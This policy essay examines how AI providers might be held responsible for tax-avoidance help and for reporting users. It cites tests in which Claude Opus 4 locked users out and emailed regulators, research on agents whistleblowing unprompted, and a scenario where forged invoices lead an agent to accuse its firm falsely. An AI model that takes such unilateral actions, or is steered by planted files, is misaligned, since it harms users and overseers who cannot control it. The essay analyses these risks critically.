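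On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that acting with care includes following relevant professional norms. On a generous reading, these norms would include the accountants' rule that a tax plan needs a credible basis in law. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to what people want the foundation of its approach, which could favour helping someone who asks for an artificial loss.

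In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in practice, though the new one puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. On his reading, the model should warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. For abusive tax avoidance that breaks no clear law, the model would probably warn the user and then help.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its place. It also suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best single response to all of them. Most people who ask how a trust inherits an asset's basis are probably students, heirs or curious owners, while most who ask for a tax loss that costs them nothing probably want something abusive. Claude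 might still help the second group if it thought the harm was small.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy bans fraud and requires businesses to have a qualified professional review any legal guidance from Claude before it reaches consumers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, bans fraud and content that facilitates illegal activity, but may allow exceptions for educational and other beneficial uses.

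All three companies therefore prohibit help with evasion, at least in general terms, but none seems to have published a rule on abusive avoidance. They can change these policies at any time, and a tax authority cannot enforce them. Models also do not always follow them. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, though these figures cover every kind of behaviour, not only refusals.

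### Five requests

**A student asks how a listed transaction works.** The model should answer in full. The IRS publishes descriptions of these schemes so that people can recognise them, and a student does not avoid tax by learning why land valuations in the easement deals were inflated. If the student then asks which appraisers will put a high value on a particular plot, the request goes beyond learning how the scheme works.

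**An owner asks for a structure for their own company.** The request can be ordinary, such as a holding company for two businesses. But if the owner supplies figures and asks for the trust documents that would produce the $80 loss, the model would be doing an adviser's work. Like an accountant under the international code, it could explain why the plan has no credible basis and suggest a lawful alternative.

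Suppose a business owner wants the company's profits taxed on the owner's personal return but missed the 15 March deadline for the form. In June, the owner asks a chatbot to prepare one dated 10 March. The model should refuse, because the date would be a false statement to the IRS. It can instead help prepare a correctly dated form, since the IRS accepts many late forms from companies that explain the delay. Similarly, when a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, OpenAI recommends that the model decline and offer help with the insurer.

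A document signed in June can truthfully record an agreement made in March if it gives the real date of signing. A model that refused every request containing the word "backdate" would turn away people who only wanted help writing such a document.

Suppose a company's owner can deduct its losses only up to the amount the owner has invested in it or lent to it. The owner tells an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as making payments, to send $100,000 to the company, then to the owner's second business, then back to the owner, and to do this four times in total. The company's books now show $400,000 in loans from the owner, who still has the original $100,000. Courts have often disregarded circular loans like these.

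Each transfer looks harmless on its own, but an agent that receives the whole instruction can see that the transfers form a circle. It may miss this if the owner asks for one transfer at a time in separate conversations. Mowshowitz reports a new note in the Model Spec that models should not get round prohibitions by delegating, which would matter if one agent handed the transfers to several others. The agent should also decide whether to refuse before it sends anything, because stopping halfway would leave $100,000 in the wrong account.

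*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal that the agent pursues by committing a crime. An owner who says only "get my tax bill as low as you can" could likewise end up with circular loans that the agent thought of. The provider would then have no improper request to refuse, so its duty would have to cover what the agent does on its own initiative.

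A user might ask about a scheme that no authority has considered, such as the common trust fund scheme that a model devised for Blair-Stanek and colleagues. The wording of the law may allow it, but a court could reject it for lack of economic substance. A refusal would rest only on the model's own prediction that the scheme would fail. An answer that explains this weakness, the possible penalty and how to disclose the position would be more useful, though it might also help someone claim the tax loss.

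### Three places to draw the line

Lawmakers could limit the duty to evasion, or extend it to listed transactions or to any position without a reasonable basis. Practitioners take a reasonable basis to mean roughly a 20% to 25% chance of winning. The table shows how each version would apply to the five requests.

| Request | Evasion only | Evasion and listed transactions | Evasion and positions without a reasonable basis |
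|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a listed scheme to a student | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Design the $80 loss for the user's company | Help | Refuse if the IRS has listed it or something very similar | Refuse if its chances are too low |
| Backdate a form | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Move money in a circle | Refuse if the owner plainly means to report fake loans | Also refuse if the IRS has listed the pattern | Refuse if the agent can see the whole circle |
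| Design a scheme nobody has considered | Help | Help until the IRS lists it | Depends on the model's own estimate |

A duty limited to evasion would be the easiest to obey, because it matches rules that providers already have and models are better at refusing obvious wrongdoing. But it would not cover most of the schemes that promoters sell, including any that are openly reported.

Extending the duty to listed transactions would give providers a public list to work from. They could test their models against every entry, and the IRS, not the provider, would be responsible for its contents. But a transaction may be listed late, as the easement deals showed. Users could also change a detail and argue that their version was not on the list. Countries without such a list would have to create one.

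This version would also block some help that the law allows. A listing is not a court judgment, and a preparer can lawfully support a listed transaction that would more likely than not succeed. The loss seems small, because few listed transactions would meet that standard and the taxpayer could still hire a preparer.

The reasonable basis test covers new schemes, but it relies on estimating a position's chance of success, the ability that models have shown least convincingly. A model whose estimates can be off by 15 percentage points either way might put a position with a 35% chance at 20% and refuse, then put one with a 10% chance at 25% and help. The test is also more lenient than the one for human preparers, who need better than even odds for a tax shelter. Raising the test to that standard would make the model refuse many more positions that are merely uncertain.

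### Knowing help, carelessness and strict liability

A duty also needs a rule about fault. The narrowest rule would punish only providers that knowingly help. American criminal law already does this, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that it seldom applies to the maker of a general tool, because a helper must intend the crime to succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court held that providing generic services that wrongdoers misuse is not enough for liability.

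Two prosecutions show the difference between adapting a service to help lawbreakers and giving them the same service as everyone else. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, had staff rewrite prostitution adverts to disguise them and coach advertisers on getting past the site's rules. Courts convicted three of the managers, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx kept carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it treated those customers like any others, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

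Just Security draws three tests from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. A general chatbot looks like FedEx on the last two tests, but it can look more like Backpage on the first because it adapts each step to the user's circumstances. Usually, though, no employee knows about the help. In 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse.

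A rule against knowingly helping would catch a company that advertised a "tax loss generator" but hardly any general AI provider. Since abusive avoidance is often not a crime, the rule would add little to existing law.

A carelessness standard, which lawyers call negligence, would reach further. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability, partly because it accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer. Strict liability can shut down a service that does more good than harm.

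Suppose a free chatbot helps a million people with their taxes each year. The help is worth $30 to each user, or $30 million in total, and the provider earns $2 per user, or $2 million. A few users abuse the chatbot and cost the public $10 million. Checking for abuse would cost $500,000 and prevent $6 million of that loss.

Under strict liability, the provider would make the check and still owe $4 million, so it would lose $2.5 million and might drop tax help. It could start charging users, but many would leave. Under negligence, it would make the check, keep $1.5 million and continue offering tax help, while the public would bear the remaining $4 million.

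Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest evidence a court could use to decide whether a provider had checked enough. They would treat an AI system's safety features as a sign of how careful its makers were, and trace blame among the developer, the business that adapted or deployed the system, and the user. In a tax case, the court could ask whether the provider had tested the model on listed schemes, whether the tax company had told the model to minimise tax by any means, and whether the customer had lied.

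Ordinary negligence law would probably not be enough, because it mainly concerns physical injury, and here the Treasury loses money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend developers' duties to some financial harm, where a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. A model that forged a dated receipt might fit that description, but one that made a mistake about trust law would not. Legislators would have to write a separate penalty for the cases this leaves out.

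Krook would go further and hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability fits tax schemes poorly, since no provider can make a model refuse every time, and a single bad answer seldom does systemic damage. Krook also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. That offence could suit cases where a promoter strips the safeguards from an open model to design schemes for sale, because a duty on providers would not reach the promoter.

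### Firms that would rather not know

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits will make AI developers less willing to investigate and disclose the risks of their models, although society depends heavily on them to do both. Suppose a provider tests its model on 36 abusive schemes and finds that it will draft the documents for 20. Under a negligence rule, that result could later be evidence that the provider knew of the problem, while a competitor that never ran the test would have no such record.

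A court could treat the failure to test as careless in itself, but it would first have to establish what a good test would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' precautions in advance.

Ball proposes a voluntary version in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability for what customers did with its models, so it could look for problems with less fear of creating evidence against itself.

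Ball designed this protection for physical harm and for property loss through crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, and it would not cover penalties written into statutes. He would allow lawmakers to add other harms if they added matching protection. For tax, a provider whose model passed regular tests on listed schemes could be exempt from the penalty for occasional bad answers.

Such protection gives a certified provider less reason to do more than the test requires, a weakness Tuch found in broad immunity for gatekeepers who report. Providers might also choose the most lenient certifier, as a company can look for a lenient auditor. Ball includes safeguards against this. A tax authority could add its own by testing certified models on unpublished schemes, and the IRS already has some from Blair-Stanek and colleagues.

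## The case for and against a duty to report

If a chatbot refuses to design the $80 loss and the owner turns to another, a report to the tax authority could still work. But most people who want AI companies to report their users are thinking about violence, and support for such reporting grew after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia after its automated systems flagged her conversations and its staff reviewed them (Anat Lior, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, 2026). The staff considered telling the police but decided against it, because OpenAI reported users only when it had evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge.

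British Columbia's premier suggested that OpenAI might have been able to prevent the attack. Nobody can know, because the police would have had to judge the attacker dangerous and intervene eight months before she acted. According to a blogger writing as arcanistzed in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, OpenAI later told the Canadian government it was strengthening its criteria for contacting the police.

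Lior models a legal duty on the 1970s case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told his doctors at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police, who thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. By Lior's count, 29 US states now impose such a duty, and 17 others allow therapists to disclose threats but don't require it.

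Lior argues that courts could extend the duty to AI companies, which may also learn that someone is dangerous. She thinks this might even be easier than it was for therapists, because users have a weaker claim to confidentiality than patients do. That argument would no longer hold if lawmakers later gave chatbot users the confidentiality that a lawyer's clients have.

She also sees serious difficulties, since even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and a user who talks about violence may not name a victim. She therefore prefers a narrow duty, limited to conversations that automated systems have already flagged.

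Lawmakers could instead copy the rules for banks, which report suspicions without having to establish that anyone committed a crime. Lawmakers could also put an independent body between the companies and the police. In the United States, companies report images of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports on to the police. A body like this could drop weak reports before an officer visited anyone, provided it had enough staff to read them.

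### Canada's unfinished bill

Canada had not enacted a reporting duty for AI companies by early December 2026. The government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

The bill does not require companies to report to the police. Under the text that the Parliament of Canada has published, a new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Companies would not have to search for harmful content. If a user expresses an intention to commit serious violence, the chatbot would have to interrupt the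 conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

Companies would also have to publish safety plans that describe how they decide whether to go to the police, and to disclose how often they do, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. The maximum fine would be C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

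Some critics think these rules would lead to large-scale reporting anyway. An opinion article in the Epoch Times on the bill's AI provisions argues that vague duties and large fines give companies a strong incentive to monitor conversations and pass them to the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects instead that mandatory reporting would apply only once harm was imminent, when safer design might have prevented the situation.

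Political pressure for stronger measures grew in September, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The prime minister promised that Parliament would address AI safety, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

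No other country seems to have enacted a law specifically requiring chatbot providers to report users. The closest is the EU's Digital Services Act, which since February 2024 has required hosting services to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service. California and New York require companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but not to report them.

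None of these rules would have much effect on tax. Bill C-34's seven categories of harmful content include incitement to violence and terrorism but not fraud. The provision closest to covering tax advice would require companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a licensed professional and gives advice that a user could reasonably rely on. That provision could apply to a chatbot that claimed to be an accountant, regardless of what it said about the $80 loss.

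### Why tax is different

The duty in *Tarasoff* depends on the danger being grave and hard to reverse. Lost tax can usually be recovered. The IRS normally has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax, with no time limit if the return is fraudulent, and it can charge interest. If a provider doesn't report the owner's plan, the IRS still has years to find the false loss on its own.

Timing also weakens the case for a duty to report. A user who asks about a scheme in November has not yet filed a return, and may give up the idea by April. A provider that reported the user in November would be accusing them of considering a tax position. A business owner who tells an AI that they left $10,000 in cash off a return may be confessing, but may also be trying to correct the mistake.

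A threat to kill is plainly unlawful, but openly claiming an artificial tax loss may not be. British accountants must normally report clients for suspected evasion, but not for openly claiming such losses.

The money-laundering rules are therefore a better model for tax than *Tarasoff*. They may already apply to some AI services in Britain. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 define a tax adviser as a firm or sole practitioner who by way of business gives "material aid, or assistance or advice" on other people's tax affairs. A company that sells personal tax advice through an AI assistant could plausibly meet that definition. If it does, it would have to report a customer who admitted hiding income, just as an accountant would. The definition fits the provider of a free general chatbot less well. No court seems to have considered the question.

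### A million tax conversations

A provider cannot have people read every conversation, so it would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose users have a million conversations about tax, one in 1,000 involves abuse, and the software catches 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

Suppose software screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are abusive. If it detects 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, it would produce 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the 10,890 reports would be correct, and the total would be more than twice the number that all British accountants and tax advisers filed in 2017–18.

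The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In the last row, a person reads each flagged conversation, keeps 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly keeps 10% of the rest.

| Assumptions | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.3% | 900 | 2,997 | 23% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
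| One conversation in 100 is abusive | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| A person checks every flag | 810 | 999 | 45% |

Human checking would help a lot and take less time than one might expect. Checking the 10,890 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. But the employee would see only what the user typed, and would have to recognise abusive avoidance as reliably as a good tax accountant. Even the 90% is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a test of software that detects such requests.

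A report can also describe a conversation correctly and still be useless because the user never claims the tax loss. If that is true of half of the 900 users, only 4% of the original reports involve an abusive return.

Reports may be worth checking even if most of them are wrong. If the police could prevent a killing by visiting 12 people, most of whom had done nothing, many would think the visits justified. In tax, the comparison is between the money recovered and the cost of checking. Suppose each of the 900 correct reports lets the IRS recover $20,000, or $18 million in total. Checking all 10,890 reports would be worthwhile if each check cost less than about $1,650. If only half of the 900 users claim the loss, the limit falls to about $830. A letter asking for documents might cost less than that, but having an examiner untangle a trust would probably cost more.

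For the duty to be worthwhile, the IRS would also have to get more from these reports than from other uses of its staff. It already proposes penalties after more than 90% of its visits to suspect tax preparers. And as Takáts's model of bank reporting shows, investigators who can't tell strong reports from weak ones may find fewer cases as the number of reports grows.

### Questions people would stop asking

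The larger harm may fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who wonders whether a cousin's cash payment counts as income might not ask a chatbot that could report them. Suppose 3% of the people behind the 999,000 harmless conversations stop asking and each loses $200 in time, fees or mistakes. Their losses would total about $6 million, a third of the $18 million the reports might bring in.

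There is some evidence that people avoid sensitive subjects when they fear being watched. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Looking up terrorism is very different from asking about a tax deduction, so the size of the effect on tax questions is unknown.

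A company might keep its users if it told them exactly what it reports and limited reports to clear admissions of fraud. People still use banks, although banks report suspicious customers. But it is easier to stop asking a chatbot about tax than to live without a bank account. Promoters of tax schemes have the strongest reason to leave, and they can run an open model on their own computers. If they left, the reports would mainly concern careless or inexperienced users.

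Chatbot users also lack the legal privilege that usually protects a client's conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled, in *United States v. Heppner*, that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the terms of service allowed Anthropic to disclose what users typed.

British law has a similar gap. When HMRC demands information, tax advisers do not normally have to disclose the advice they gave a client, but this exemption covers only advisers whom somebody has "appointed", and a chatbot would be hard to describe that way. A reporting duty would widen the gap between people who use advisers and people who use chatbots, because the tax authority would receive the questions of those who can't afford an adviser.

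Congress could narrow the gap by giving chatbots a version of the limited privilege that accountants have. But the lack of privilege also weakens the case for a reporting duty. If the IRS can obtain a conversation by legal order once it suspects someone, it has less need for the provider to report that conversation.

### Searching for the government

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A company that reads its customers' messages for its own reasons and reports what it finds doesn't normally violate it. But if the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent.

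Congress avoided this problem when it required online companies to report images of child sexual abuse. Companies must report the images they know about, but the law expressly does not require them to look for any. Large companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time.

This design has a weakness, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. In 2023 Facebook filed more than 17 million reports and Apple filed 267. Apple encrypts much of what its customers send and had abandoned a plan to scan their photos. It had privacy reasons for both decisions, and the reporting law allowed both.

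Lior expects a duty to protect to have the same problem, because companies might stop monitoring to avoid learning anything that triggers it. She thinks courts would probably reject deliberate ignorance as a defense where companies know that serious harm is happening. Courts seem more likely to do so after a killing than after an artificial tax loss.

The comparison with child abuse images is also weak because tax evasion is harder to detect accurately. Many of the images are copies of ones the authorities have already identified, so software can match them with very few mistakes, and possessing them is a crime in itself. Tax has no equivalent, since two users may type nearly the same question about a trust, one to comply with the law and the other to evade tax.

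Using an intermediary would not necessarily avoid Fourth Amendment limits. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children opened the email and its other attachments. A federal appeals court held that the Center was acting for the government and that opening the email and those attachments was a search. A court could reach the same conclusion about an independent body that opened conversations a provider had not read.

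Defenders of a duty to report can cite a 1974 Supreme Court decision upholding a law that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. But in 2018 the Court ruled that the police normally need a warrant for records showing where a person's phone has been, even though a phone company holds them. A year of someone's conversations with a chatbot reveals much more than a cash deposit, so a court might well treat those conversations like the phone records.

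### When the model sends the report

The discussion so far has assumed that a company makes the report, with staff who can check a suspicion and answer for a mistake. The model itself could also contact the authorities without being asked. For example, an AI agent that prepares a company's accounts may have access to email, and could write to the IRS if it found a second set of books.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once the model had exhausted other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to "basically rule out" doing so. Anthropic argues that Claude's judgement isn't good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It accepts that this may fall short of what an exemplary human professional would do. Claude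 can still raise its concerns or decline to continue.

Earlier models did sometimes report people. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could lock users out of computer systems or email regulators and journalists about serious wrongdoing when it had the necessary tools and instructions to act boldly. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a range of staged scenarios and found that the rate of reporting varied widely between model families. A system prompt that encouraged the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did more tools and a detailed workflow.

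These results are a strong argument against relying on models to report on their own initiative. Whether the tax authority heard about a company would depend on which model the company used and how a deployer had worded the instructions. An agent with a simple task might report false books that an agent with many tasks would leave unmentioned.

People could also exploit a model that reports on its own. A competitor could get a firm's AI agent to accuse the firm of fraud by slipping forged invoices into the files the agent reads. An accountant might call the supplier to check an invoice before accusing anyone, but the agent might have no way to do so, or might not try.

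A provider could instead let the model flag the conversation to the provider's own staff. The model would then work as the detector in the earlier calculation, with the same false alarms, but the staff would decide whether to do anything, and the company would be responsible for their decision.

### Reporting schemes instead of people

A provider could send the tax authority descriptions of the schemes people are asking about without naming anyone. Britain's disclosure rules already separate the description of a scheme from the list of clients who use it.

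This handles false alarms much better. Suppose 600 of the 900 correctly flagged conversations concern three marketed schemes, with 200 conversations about each, and the 9,990 false flags are spread over 500 harmless subjects, at about 20 each. If the provider reports only subjects that come up at least 100 times, the authority receives three reports, all of them useful.

False alarms would be spread less evenly in practice. The software might flag every question about family trusts and send the authority a report of 2,000 suspicious conversations. An official could recognise the mistake once and dismiss all 2,000 together, and nobody would receive a letter or have to explain anything.

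The technology largely exists. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which uses a model to group conversations by subject and drops groups with too few users. OpenAI has published counts of the tax questions people ask ChatGPT.

Anonymous reports could also alert officials early. The IRS listed the easement deals after investors had claimed billions of dollars in deductions. A sudden rise in questions about buying shares in undeveloped land for a tax deduction might have drawn attention sooner. A newspaper article could also have caused such a rise, so officials would have to look for other evidence that anyone was selling the deals.

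The minimum number would hide a scheme that one promoter designed in a single long conversation or that the model invented for one owner. Lowering the minimum would catch more of these schemes, but a description of an unusual transaction can identify the only company that has made it. Providers would also need permission to analyse conversations for this purpose, and some deployers' contracts would forbid it.

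For unusual schemes, a provider could test whether its model can find new tax loopholes and send them to the tax authority, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues did with their 36 schemes. This would not involve any user's conversations.

### Records and access to chat logs

A tax authority that already suspects someone can read that person's conversations with an AI only if the provider or the user has kept them. US return preparers must keep a copy of each return, or a list of the clients whose returns they prepared, for three years. Lawmakers could require a company that sells a tax assistant to keep the conversations behind each return for the same period.

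The rule would fit a general chatbot poorly, because the provider would have to work out which conversations concerned tax or keep all of them. A large store of private conversations also attracts thieves. Bill C-34 sensibly limits how long a different kind of record is kept. A social media company that removes content inciting violence must keep it for a year and then, in most cases, destroy it.

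In November 2026 British newspapers reported that HMRC might ask AI companies for records of people's tax conversations. The reports refer to draft legislation from July. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't mention AI and wouldn't give HMRC unrestricted access to chatbot conversations. Ingham's *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft closed on 7 September. The changes to HMRC's information powers would take effect once the Finance Bill 2026–27 receives Royal Assent, according to ICAEW's *Government publishes draft Finance Bill legislation*. That should happen in 2027.

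The UK government's draft would amend section 114 of the Finance Act 2008, which lets HMRC inspect computers that hold tax records. It would replace "any computer and any associated apparatus or material" with "anything". It would also extend the duty to give HMRC reasonable help to anyone who "created, developed or produced" the thing being inspected, which could include an AI provider.

In its explanatory notes, the UK government (2026) gives software logic, metadata and transaction logs as examples of what HMRC could inspect, including on systems that other companies run. It adds that section 114 gives HMRC no independent right to information, so HMRC must first have a right to it under another power.

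If HMRC is checking the return of a British owner who claimed an artificial loss, it can send the owner a notice demanding information it reasonably requires for the check. It normally needs the owner's agreement or a tribunal's approval to demand information from the chatbot's provider. If it gets either, the amended section 114 could help it inspect the system that holds the conversation and require the provider's staff to explain it. HMRC could not search all conversations for people who had asked about artificial losses.

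Another clause would let HMRC ask for more details about people it can't yet name. HMRC can already require a business to identify a taxpayer if HMRC holds information from which the business can work out who the person is, but it can ask only for a name, last known address and date of birth. The draft would add other identifiers, such as an email address. An anonymous report that 200 people asked about a scheme would give HMRC nothing to trace, but one that included conversation numbers might let it ask who was behind each number. Lawmakers who wanted the reports to stay anonymous would have to keep such numbers out of them.

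The IRS has a broader tool, the "John Doe" summons, which lets it demand records about a group of people it can't name. A court must agree that the group is identifiable, that there is a reasonable basis for believing its members may have broken tax law, and that the information isn't readily available elsewhere. When the IRS sought records on all American customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, it eventually got a court order for about 14,000 of the larger accounts. Asking a chatbot how a listed scheme works would be a poor reason for suspicion. A court might be more willing to approve a summons for users who had the chatbot draft documents for such a scheme.

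Access after the event avoids most of the false alarms, because the authority looks for a conversation only once it has a suspicious return. It can still discourage people from asking questions, though probably less than a duty to report would. The same British draft bill would require taxpayers to act when they become aware of an error in a return, and a chat log could show when a chatbot pointed it out. That record would help an honest user who corrected the return promptly, and it would give HMRC evidence against a user who ignored the warning.
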